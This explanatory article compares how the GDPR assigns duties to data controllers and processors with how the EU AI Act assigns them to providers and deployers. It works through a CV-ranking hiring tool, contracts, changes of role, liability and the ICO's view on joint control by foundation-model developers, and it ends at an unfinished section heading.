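# The GDPR's controllers and processors as a model for dividing duties under the EU AI Act

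## The roles in the two laws and why people compare them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for artificial intelligence (AI) systems according to the risks they pose, and for the most versatile AI models according to their capabilities. Several companies are usually involved in the same activity under both laws, so legislators had to decide which company is responsible for what.

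The GDPR splits organisations into controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, who handle the data for a controller. The AI Act splits them into providers, who put AI on the market, and deployers, who use it. Trade associations, lawyers and regulators have compared the two splits since the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. People often mix up two questions when comparing them. The first is whether the GDPR's roles are a good pattern for dividing duties in an AI law. The second is whether an AI company that handles personal data is a controller or a processor under the current GDPR. A lawyer can answer the second question for a software company without having a view on the first.

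### Controllers and processors

Article 4 of the GDPR defines the controller as whoever, alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, from collecting it to deleting it. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, explains purposes and means as the "why" and the "how", and a controller must have influence over both. The controller can leave minor technical choices to others. A company that keeps a backup of its customer data with a cloud service remains the controller, even though the service picks the hardware and the security settings. The controller decides which data to process, whose data they are, how long to process them and who may receive them. A supplier that starts making those decisions becomes a controller too.

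A processor is a separate organisation that processes personal data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions, like a call centre that rings prospects for another company's sales campaign. Joint controllers are two or more parties that together decide the purposes and means of the processing, though their responsibility may not be equal. The EU's Court of Justice reads that category broadly. It held that Facebook and Fashion ID, an online clothes shop with a Facebook "Like" button on its page, were joint controllers for collecting and transmitting visitors' data, since both benefited.

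Articles 24 to 28 set out what follows from holding these roles:

- Article 24 makes the controller responsible for technical and organisational measures that ensure compliance, in proportion to the risk. The controller must also be able to demonstrate that compliance.
- Under Article 25 the controller must build data protection into the processing from the design stage, and its default settings must limit processing to the data that each purpose needs.
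- Article 26 requires joint controllers to settle openly which of them does what. People can still exercise their rights against any of them.
- Under Article 27 most controllers and processors outside the EU that fall under the GDPR must appoint a representative inside it.
- Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. It also requires a contract that binds the processor to documented instructions, meaning the controller's recorded orders.

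Processors have a few duties of their own. They must keep records, secure the data, cooperate with the authorities and tell the controller about breaches. The controller has nearly all the other duties under the GDPR.

An organisation holds its role for a particular act of processing, so the same company can hold different roles in different acts. *AI Meets the GDPR* gives the example of a company that trains models and sells one to a bank to predict whether loan applicants will default. The model company is the controller for its training data. The bank is the controller for its customers' data when it runs the predictions, however much influence the model company keeps over how the algorithm works. If the model company computes the scores for the bank on its own servers, it is the bank's processor for that step. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national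 data protection authorities, takes the same approach to AI training data. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, call for a case-by-case analysis of who holds which role in each act of processing.

### Providers and deployers

The AI Act uses "provider" for two different kinds of business. A model provider develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Such a model, like the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many distinct tasks and go into many different systems. A system provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. If that system contains an AI model, the system provider is also a downstream provider, whether the model is its own or another company's. A deployer is anyone who uses an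 AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

Because of the words "has one developed", a company that hires a machine-learning specialist to build a tool, then sells the tool under its own name, is the provider. The law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out in *The roles of the provider and deployer in AI systems and models* (2024) that the specialist may have no role under the Act. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a contractor that handles personal data on someone else's behalf is at least a processor.

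Most of the Act's requirements concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use in fields such as recruitment, exam scoring or credit (Annex III of the Act). Others are safety components of products that EU safety law already covers, or are such products themselves (Annex I). Before a high-risk system reaches the market, its provider must manage its risks, check that the training and testing data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and write technical documentation and instructions for use. The provider must also design the system to log events, to allow human oversight, and to be accurate, robust and secure. The system must then undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against these requirements, before the provider signs a formal declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and household appliances. After the sale, the provider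 must keep monitoring the system, correct faults and report serious incidents.

The deployer of a high-risk system has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, monitor the system and keep its logs. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and representative. It must also report serious incidents and tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services and a few other deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. Model providers have separate duties, mostly to document their models and inform the companies that build on them.

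### Rights law and product law

The GDPR puts its main burden on the party that decides how personal data are used, while the AI Act puts it on the party that makes the AI system, because the two laws come from different traditions. The GDPR gives effect to the right to data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Every act of processing puts a person's data at stake, so duties attach to each one and naturally fall on whoever chose to process the data.

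The AI Act comes from EU product-safety law, and its main legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. Graux and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Parliament, found that the Commission's 2021 impact assessment treated AI primarily as a risky category of product. Product law traditionally addresses manufacturers and distributors, and its duties apply when someone places a product on the market. The Act departs from this model by adding lighter duties for users and by protecting fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Because of that protection of rights, calling the Act "product law" and the GDPR "rights law" slightly oversimplifies the difference. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the Act as product-safety regulation infused with a concern for individual rights.

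The two laws also assign roles in different situations. A company that trains a model on personal data and then shelves it was a controller from the day it collected the data, but it is not a provider because it has placed nothing on the market. Conversely, an AI safety component in a power grid can have a provider and a deployer, with all the high-risk duties, but no controller, because it may process no personal data. Any scheme that translates one set of roles into the other has to handle cases where only one of the laws assigns roles.

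### Who draws the comparison, and for what

The broadest version comes from *AI Developers and Deployers*, a short policy paper published in March 2023 by BSA, the software trade association. BSA asked legislators to write separate duties for companies that develop AI systems and companies that deploy them. It cited as precedent privacy laws in the United States, Europe, Asia and Latin America, which separate controllers from processors. The argument rests on what each company can know and control. In BSA's example, a developer designs a system that sorts loan applications for a bank. The developer can describe the training data, but only the bank meets applicants and approves loans, so the bank is better placed to judge whether its lending is fair. BSA therefore wanted developers to document a system's design, limitations and testing, and deployers to assess how it is actually used.

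This is an argument for having two roles with matching duties. BSA did not claim that a developer is a kind of processor or a deployer a kind of controller. The example would not support that claim, because a processor handles data on its customer's instructions, while a developer that designs a product and sells it to fifty banks is doing its own work.

Two years earlier, in its August 2021 recommendations on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, BSA did not mention controllers or processors, but it borrowed the GDPR's test almost word for word. It wrote that the party that "determines the purposes and means" by which a model "is trained and/or used" should bear the greatest responsibility for compliance. It also warned against applying pure product-safety principles to AI, which it considered much closer to a service.

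The GDPR assigns roles according to who determines the purposes and means of a given act of processing. BSA's version of the test is less decisive because its "and/or" joins two activities, so when one company trains a model and another uses it, both meet the test. BSA's solution was that a customer that puts general-purpose AI to a high-risk use should count as the provider, instead of the AI's developer. BSA's members at the time included Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Salesforce, which sell software to other businesses and would have gained from that rule. The point about who knows the actual use is still fair, but the 2021 paper asked for considerably more than the 2023 one.

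Lawyers tend to make a narrower claim. Stephenson Harwood compared the two laws only on how to determine who holds a role. Under both, the role depends on the facts, so a contract that labels a company a "deployer" does not make it one. This is sound, but the relevant facts differ. For a controller, they concern who actually makes the decisions about data, while for a system provider they include whose name is on the product, which a company can choose deliberately.

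In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. They asked legislators to assign responsibilities under the Act clearly and to pay attention to consistency with the roles of controller and processor, since the two sets of rules "are not congruent". They expected that in most cases the controller would be the user of an AI system (the proposal's word for the deployer) and not its provider. In their example, an organisation that uses a facial recognition system is the controller, so the proposal's risk assessment, which fell on providers, would not bind it.

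As a remedy, the authorities proposed that the provider first make a general risk assessment, since it cannot foresee every use. The user would then carry out a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's study of risks to individuals, for its own setting. The user would have to look more closely even if the provider had found that the system was not high-risk. The authorities treated the two sets of roles as overlapping and in need of coordination, but did not treat one as the model for the other. They gave no figures for "most cases", and they were writing about a proposal that had no rules for general-purpose models.

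The Commission and the Board have been preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) reported in June that a final version could come by the end of the year. A Board official listed transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability as topics, but did not name the allocation of roles.

### One hiring tool under both laws

An employer buys a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. A software vendor sells the tool under its own name and runs it on its own servers, using a general-purpose model from another company. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use.

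| Company | Role under the AI Act | Role under the GDPR when the tool ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Model provider | Probably a further processor if applicants' data reach its servers; otherwise none |
| Vendor | System provider and downstream provider (heavier duties) | Probably processor (lighter duties) |
| Employer | Deployer (lighter duties) | Controller (heavier duties) |

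The employer is the controller because it decides to assess these people, for this job, with this tool. The vendor is probably a processor, but this depends on the set-up. If the employer ran the software on its own machines and the vendor never saw a CV, the vendor would have no GDPR role in the ranking. If the vendor kept the CVs to improve its product, it would be a controller for that use.

The two laws place the heavier burden on opposite parties. If the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their careers, an applicant can take this up under the GDPR with the employer, which must have a legal basis for the processing, explain it, and answer requests for access or objections to an automated decision. Under the AI Act, the authorities would first ask the vendor how it tested the system for bias and whether its documentation covers the problem. They would then ask the employer whether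 it followed the instructions for use and had someone competent checking the rankings. Someone used to the GDPR might wrongly assume that the employer, as the customer, answers for nearly everything under the AI Act too.

### What applies now

The vendor's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was six days before the duties for recruitment tools and other Annex III uses would have begun. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

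| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers; governance rules; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, covering AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
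| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

The AI Act already requires both the vendor and the employer to support AI literacy among their staff, a duty the Omnibus softened from having to ensure it. Otherwise, the hiring tool is mainly subject to the GDPR today, and the employer has most of the legal duties until December 2027.

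## How instructions, contracts and changes of role work in each law

Both laws use instructions, contracts and rules on changing roles to govern relations between companies, and several of these provisions look similar in the text. The GDPR's provisions already apply, but the AI Act's, in Articles 13, 25 and 26, belong to the postponed high-risk rules, so no authority has enforced them yet.

### Instructions

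Under Article 28(3)(a) of the GDPR, a processor may handle personal data, or transfer it outside the EU, only on the controller's documented instructions. The exception is when EU or national law requires the processor to do otherwise.

Under the AI Act, the supplier instructs the customer, because the provider of a high-risk system writes its instructions for use. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists the duties of deployers, starting with using the system in accordance with those instructions. *Article 13*, on the same site, lists the instructions' minimum content, including the system's intended purpose, the accuracy a deployer can expect, foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, and the measures for human oversight. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover how the system performs on particular groups of people.

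A controller's instruction under the GDPR is an order about particular data, such as "delete these files after six months", and the controller can change it later. The AI Act's instructions for use are closer to a manual. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines them as information about a system's intended purpose and proper use, and a provider can give the same ones to every customer.

A deployer under the AI Act is not equivalent to a processor under the GDPR, although in both laws the party that writes the instructions has the heavier duties. A controller gives instructions because the processing serves its own purposes, while a provider gives them because it built and tested the system. An employer that uses a hiring tool, for example, does not run it on the provider's behalf, and the provider does not decide whom the employer hires. Treating the deployer as the controller and the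 provider as the processor does not work either, because a processor has no power to give its customer binding instructions.

A vendor that hosts a hiring tool for an employer both gives and receives instructions, and these can conflict. For example, the employer, as controller, might order the vendor to delete all records of each ranking after a month. Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The employer would therefore have to show that the GDPR requires the shorter period. The vendor also cannot use its AI Act duties as a reason to ignore the employer's orders about data, because Article 2(7), as amended in 2026, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two narrow provisions, one on using sensitive data to correct bias and one on supervised test environments.

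Both laws also cover instructions that may be unlawful or harmful. A processor that thinks an instruction breaches data protection law must immediately tell the controller. If a deployer has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires it to tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and to stop using the system.

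Under Article 26(9) of the AI Act, deployers that have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR must use the information the provider supplies under Article 13. This resembles the two-stage assessment that the data protection authorities proposed in 2021. For example, an employer that uses a tool to rank job applicants can get the tool's error rates and known weaknesses from the vendor, but it must still decide for itself whether ranking its applicants by machine is necessary and proportionate.

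The same information can then go into the fundamental rights impact assessment that some deployers must carry out under Article 27 of the AI Act. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) criticised the data protection and fundamental rights assessments for differing in scope, supervision and procedure, which created duplication. They recommended that authorities recognise each other's assessments. The 2026 amendment only lets a deployer include or refer to parts of its data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, where those parts already meet an obligation.

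### Written agreements

The GDPR requires a contract, or another binding legal act, whenever a processor handles data for a controller. The AI Act requires a written agreement one step further up the value chain, between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the amended wording.

| | GDPR, Article 28 | AI Act, Article 25(4) |
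|---|---|---|
| Parties | Controller and processor | Provider of a high-risk system and its supplier |
| Trigger | Processing on the controller's behalf | Supply of a system, model, tool, service, component or process used in the high-risk system |
| Main content | Instructions, confidentiality, security, help with people's rights, deletion or return of data, audits | Information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance |
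| Suppliers further up | The controller must authorise them, and the same data protection obligations bind them | No rule on approval or on passing obligations up |
| Standard terms | The Commission or a national authority may adopt clauses | The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms |
| Exemption | None for open-source suppliers | Free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose AI models |

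The GDPR contract mainly limits what the processor may do with the data and gives the controller the means to check. The AI Act's agreement instead requires the supplier to help the provider of the high-risk system meet the provider's own legal duties. Article 25(4) does not limit what the supplier may do with its model or component elsewhere.

The difference is clearest in the rules on sub-processors. Under the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. If that authorisation is general rather than specific, the processor must tell the controller about any planned changes so that the controller can object. The first processor stays fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet its obligations. Under the AI Act, an employer has no say over which model its vendor builds on. Article 13 requires the instructions for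 use to name the provider and any authorised representative, but not the company that supplied the model.

The Act doesn't require a contract between the vendor and the employer either. They will have one anyway, because the vendor is selling to the employer, and if the vendor is a processor, the GDPR will determine much of the contract's content.

Companies don't have to use either the GDPR's standard clauses or the AI Office's model terms. The GDPR's clauses carry more legal weight because Article 28 itself allows parties to base their contract on them, and the Commission has had a set in place since June 2021. Article 25 of the AI Act attaches no legal effect to the model terms. It only requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, to take sector-specific needs into account and publish any terms free of charge.

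The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier may provide under Article 25(4), so the rule now expressly covers models. This was previously implied, because the old exemption for open-source tools excluded general-purpose models. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3, but paragraph 3 concerns product manufacturers and requires no disclosure, while the supplier agreement is in paragraph 4. This looks like a drafting slip, but suppliers and customers could argue over whether the protection applies to their agreement.

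### When a company changes role

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the regulation's rules by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. If a payroll company starts using its clients' salary data to sell market research, it takes on a controller's duties for the research, while its clients remain controllers for their payrolls.

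Article 25(1) of the AI Act turns a distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else into the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which stays high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

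These are ordinary business moves, not breaches, and rebranding can leave the system unchanged. The rebranding rule also applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. The provision does not make clear whether such a contract transfers the legal role or only the work, so a company that rebrands a system is safer assuming that it still has to answer to the authorities.

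A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), applies the triggers to hypothetical cases, several of which concern hiring.

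| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A retailer takes a tool assessed for ranking entry-level applicants, uses it to judge staff for promotion, and adds attendance data and video analysis | Probably a substantial modification, so the retailer becomes the provider |
| The retailer uses the unchanged tool for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear |
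| The retailer alters the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu | Unclear |
| The vendor swaps the underlying general-purpose model for a newer one | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |
| A company builds a CV filter on a general-purpose chat system | The company becomes the provider |
| HR staff use a general office assistant to summarise and compare CVs | Unclear |

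Schnurr observes that a provider can choose how broadly to define the scope of its first assessment, and so decide in advance who will bear the cost of reassessment. It can protect its customers from that cost by planning for retraining and adjustable weights rather than assessing a single narrow configuration. A processor's contract has no comparable effect, because the GDPR always assigns roles by who made the decision about the data.

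General-purpose systems are harder because they usually have no first assessment to compare against. If summarising CVs with an office assistant made an employer a provider, a great many employers would be providers, which Schnurr thinks would defeat the Act's aim of proportionate regulation. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may also end up in a high-risk use that nobody chose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more generally in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's assumption of clearly separated roles is liable to fail when systems act and adapt on their own. The GDPR has a related difficulty because it also depends on someone having determined a purpose.

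Risk can change without anyone changing role. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital links four AI systems from different vendors, and one vendor recalibrates its risk score in a planned update. Two other systems rely on that score and may now work outside the range their vendors tested, even though no system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

When a role changes, the GDPR adds a responsible party, whereas the AI Act replaces the existing one. Under Article 25(2) of the AI Act, the first provider is no longer the provider of that specific system. The new provider must take on all the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, for a system it may not have built. The first provider must therefore cooperate closely and supply the necessary information, technical access and other assistance.

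That general duty dates from 2024. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council spelled out what it includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The first provider's duties to cooperate and hand over documents fall away if it "has clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk system. The 2024 wording of this exemption mentioned only the duty to hand over documents, and the amendment added the duty to cooperate. Read literally, the exemption disapplies the whole of Article 25(2), including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role. But the rest of the clause refers only to cooperation and documents, so legislators probably meant to remove just those duties. The exemption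 makes little sense for a system that was high-risk from the start. It suits companies that sell general-purpose systems and do not want to support their use in recruitment or credit scoring.

A company that forbids high-risk use in one line of its terms could leave a customer with all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to fulfil them. This exemption is arguably fair, since a company that never agreed to serve a high-risk market should not have to share that information whenever a customer ignores the terms. But Schnurr noted that Article 25(4), on supplier agreements, contains no such exemption, so a company that forbids high-risk use might still owe assistance once a customer builds its system into a high-risk one.

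The amendment did not resolve that conflict or specify where a provider must state the restriction, whether the provider must back it with technical safeguards, or whether a customer that modifies a system must tell the first provider. Schnurr wrote before the final text appeared, and the new list answers part of his request for clarity about documents and access. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in keeping these duties narrow, but the gaps he identified are visible in the legislation.

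The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. In June 2026 its AI Office was still preparing both, according to Schnurr, although draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were already out. Modifying a model rather than a system raises separate questions under the rules for general-purpose models.

### Compensation

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage, financial or otherwise, from a breach of the regulation has a right to compensation. In its 2023 *Österreichische Post* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that claimants must show actual damage as well as a breach, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness.

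A controller is liable for damage from unlawful processing in which it was involved. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Either is exempt if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. If several controllers or processors are responsible for damage from the same processing, Article 82(4) makes each of them liable for all of it. For example, if a vendor leaks applicants' CVs through poor security, and the employer never checked whether the vendor was competent, an applicant can claim the full amount from either. Whichever pays can then recover the other's share.

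The AI Act has no equivalent. A person can complain to a market surveillance authority and, for most Annex III uses, ask the deployer to explain a decision that significantly affects them, but neither step leads to compensation. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original Act, leaves compensation to other laws, such as those on product liability.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to sue under national fault-based rules. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

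The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, did pass and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of fault, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, also becomes a manufacturer, much as under Article 25 of the AI Act. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them. Breaking mandatory safety requirements can create a presumption that the product was defective, so an AI Act violation may help a claimant.

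However, the Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It therefore helps a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely economic loss do not by themselves create liability, so the Directive does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool.

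That applicant would have to rely on equality law or the GDPR, and both place liability mainly on the employer. If the vendor built a biased tool but handled the data as instructed, it is probably not liable as a processor under Article 82 of the GDPR. The AI Act requires the vendor to test the tool for bias but gives the applicant no claim against the vendor if it fails to.

### Customers who cannot direct their cloud supplier

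The GDPR's contract model assumes that the controller can instruct its processor. In practice, large cloud suppliers usually write the contract, offer every customer the same terms and decide how the service works. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a supplier may draft the terms, but does not accept weak bargaining power as an excuse for signing unlawful ones. A small firm remains the controller, and responsible, even if it could not negotiate the terms.

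In July 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the EU institutions' licence agreement with Microsoft let the company define and change the terms of its own data processing. In the Supervisor's view, this gave Microsoft a broad right to act as a controller. The institutions later negotiated a new agreement, and in May 2021 the Supervisor opened an investigation into the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, the company's package of office software and cloud services.

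In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 had broken Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, which applies rules much like the GDPR's to EU institutions. The Commission had not sufficiently specified which types of personal data Microsoft could collect or for what purposes, and had not ensured adequate protection for data leaving the European Economic Area. The Supervisor ordered it to bring its use of the software into line and to suspend certain transfers by 9 December 2024. The Supervisor addressed the order to the Commission, as the customer, although much of the problem lay in how Microsoft's service worked.

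The Supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission agreed tighter terms with Microsoft. The new terms specified which data Microsoft could process and for what purposes, bound it to documented instructions and restricted data transfers. The contract model can therefore work with a very large supplier. But this result took a regulator's order, four years and a customer that negotiates for the EU's institutions, and most companies that buy office software have none of these.

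Long supplier chains make the controller's position harder still. In Opinion 22/2024, the Board concluded that controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available and must verify that each offers sufficient guarantees. They can vary the depth of these checks with the risk, and they may rely on information from their own processor. They need not routinely collect every sub-processing contract, but they keep final responsibility. An employer whose hiring tool sends CVs to a cloud host and then to a model company should therefore be able to name both.

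The AI Act places the main duties directly on the vendor, which spares the employer most of this work. The same imbalance then arises between the vendor and its own supplier. A small vendor that builds a hiring tool on a large company's model depends on that company for information about how the model behaves. Article 25(4) requires both to specify the necessary help in a written agreement, but if the model company offers too little, the vendor still has to pass the conformity assessment. In practice, it may have to accept the terms or find another model.

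## Whether controller and processor roles fit companies that supply foundation models

A company that sends its customers' details to an online storage service knows roughly what the service does with the data, even if it may have no say over the contract. If it sends them to a general-purpose AI model (a "foundation model" in much data protection writing), it often cannot find out what the developer trained the model on or why the model gives a particular answer. In August 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, argued that this can make the supplier a joint controller and not just a processor. The UK GDPR defines the roles in the same way as the EU's, so the argument is relevant in the EU, though not binding there.

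Anyone who recommends the GDPR's roles as a pattern for an AI law assumes that these roles work under the GDPR itself. That assumption looks weaker if regulators and companies cannot agree on which role a company that supplies foundation models holds.

### The ICO's argument

The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* calls the two sides developers and deployers. Its deployers include companies that build products on someone else's model, which the AI Act would treat as system providers, so "customers" is a safer word for them. The reasoning has five steps:

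1. A controller is whoever has real influence over the "overarching decisions" about processing, meaning its nature, scope, context and purpose.
2. The developer makes many of these decisions before any customer arrives. It chooses the training data, the model's architecture, the settings that govern training, the safeguards and the way it distributes the model.
3. Those choices partly fix how the model will process data later, including how accurate or biased it is and whether it leaks training data.
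4. Customers of closed-access models, which they can use without seeing the weights or training data, usually can neither examine those choices nor change them.
5. The developer is therefore unlikely to be a mere processor when customers use the model, and joint control is more likely.

The ICO accepts that the customer often decides the purpose and context of the processing. For example, a law firm that uses a language model to summarise legal documents has chosen the business problem and the setting. The ICO doubts whether the customer also decides the nature and scope of the processing.

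This leaves a gap before the fifth step, because a controller determines both purposes and means, and the first four steps mostly concern means. On purposes, the ICO says only that developers and customers often share objectives. *Is anyone really a processor in the age of AI?* (Duhs, 2026) cites European Data Protection Board guidance that a processor has no purpose of its own beyond its business interest in providing the service. A developer that simply charges the law firm for summaries seems to fit that description. The developer chose the training data, but not the firm's clients or the documents about them.

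The argument is more convincing when the model itself causes the harm. If the model invents facts about a client because of how the developer trained it, the law firm can correct the summary but not the training. Making the firm solely responsible would give it a duty it cannot fully carry out.

The ICO said a developer can be a processor rather than a joint controller if it acts on the customer's instructions and gives the customer enough information to verify compliance. A developer may also have no role under the GDPR if it has only produced a tool that others run. The ICO advised customers who lack control to ask the developer for information or to identify the developer as the controller. This gives secretive developers a reason to disclose more, since doing so could reduce their duties. It also stretches the usual test for a controller, which depends on making decisions about the processing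 rather than understanding them.

### A closed-access model sold as a service

The ICO applied its reasoning to an invented company, A, which trains a model called Core and sells company B access to it. A also fine-tunes Core for B, training it further on a narrower set of data, and calls the result Core-2.

| Stage | A's role | B's role |
|---|---|---|
| A collects data, trains Core, fine-tunes it with its own data and builds its own consumer app | Controller | None |
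| B sends its customers' data to A for fine-tuning | Most likely processor, if it acts for B and B can verify its guarantees | Controller |
| A fine-tunes Core with B's data to make Core-2 | Processor or joint controller | Controller or joint controller |
| A runs Core-2 on its own cloud to produce outputs for B | Processor or joint controller | Controller or joint controller |
| A uses what people type into Core-2 to train Core further | Separate controller | Separate controller, which must arrange to share the data |

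A's role is uncertain in the two stages that B is paying for. A is a processor in those stages if B has meaningful influence over the overarching decisions. Otherwise the ICO would treat them as joint controllers, even if B's influence is small, because their purposes and means produce a single, inseparable outcome. Many customers send their questions to the same model as everyone else, without fine-tuning it. They have even less influence than B, so the ICO's reasoning supports joint control more strongly in their case.

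In the chain behind a hiring tool, if the model company were a joint controller with the employer instead of a further processor, it would need its own legal basis for handling the CVs, and applicants could send it their requests directly. Article 26 of the GDPR would also require it to agree with the employer on how to divide their GDPR duties, but the two may have no contract with each other, and the employer may not have chosen the model. The ICO's scenario has only two companies, so it does not show how such an arrangement would work among three.

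### Open release

The roles are easier to assign when the model leaves the developer's servers. The ICO calls a model "open-access" if anyone can obtain and modify its weights or other essential parts. A company that modifies such a model and runs it on its own computers probably decides the purposes of its processing independently, which makes it a separate controller.

In the ICO's second scenario, A sells B a copy of Core, and B combines it with other software in a public search application called LookUp. B is the controller for LookUp and for any later training on people's searches. If B hires a consultancy to analyse the mood of those searches, the consultancy is normally a processor, but it could become a joint controller if B's instructions are so general that it has to use a lot of its own judgement. A "could be" a controller for selling the copy, depending on whether someone could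 identify people from the model itself.

The same uncertainty affects open release, because publishing a model that contains personal data is itself processing. The developer cannot recall the model afterwards, and others may remove its safeguards. The ICO therefore wants developers to erase or anonymise the data first. If they cannot, it recommends "structured access", which puts technical and organisational limits on how others can use the model.

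The ICO points out that open and closed are the ends of a spectrum, and many releases fall between them. The controller and processor roles fit best at the open end, where the customer really can make its own decisions.

### The consultation and the industry's objections

In its follow-up, *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, the ICO reports that it received 16 responses, including five from technology companies, four from industry groups and two from law firms. Seven of the 16 came through a survey, and five of those seven respondents agreed with the ICO's initial analysis. Seven respondents are too few to show much about industry opinion, and the ICO gave no equivalent count for the nine responses it received by email.

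Developers accepted that they are controllers when they build models. Technology companies and trade bodies generally held that developers are only processors once customers use the models, because they then have too little influence over purposes or means. Some, including two developers, accepted joint control in certain situations, but argued that customers usually have entirely separate purposes, for example when they fine-tune a model, which would make the parties separate controllers.

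The ICO kept its position, replying that a developer's earlier decisions may leave customers without meaningful control, and that each party's role depends on the information and control the developer gives them. It called joint control more likely where both parties have "shared objectives or influence". This wording would let influence alone count towards joint control, which matters because the companies had disputed whether they had a purpose in the processing.

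One technology company said joint control creates confusion and that clear contracts with defined roles and liabilities would be better. The ICO answered that joint controllers need not share every duty equally. They can agree to divide the tasks, but no contract can override the facts about who controls the processing. This answers the complaint about equal responsibility but is less helpful to a company that wants to know its role before signing a contract. Many respondents asked for more worked examples.

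In *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?*, the law firm Cripps mostly supported the ICO's reasoning but questioned how developers, their customers and the many other companies in the chain would divide the duties in practice.

A trade body also warned that a dominant company could push its obligations onto the weaker party, and that complicated arrangements could delay replies to people who ask for their data. The ICO's published response does not address bargaining power. Unequal bargaining power is a real problem, but it is not a good reason to prefer processor contracts, since large suppliers usually write those too.

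### How EU courts came to accept control through influence

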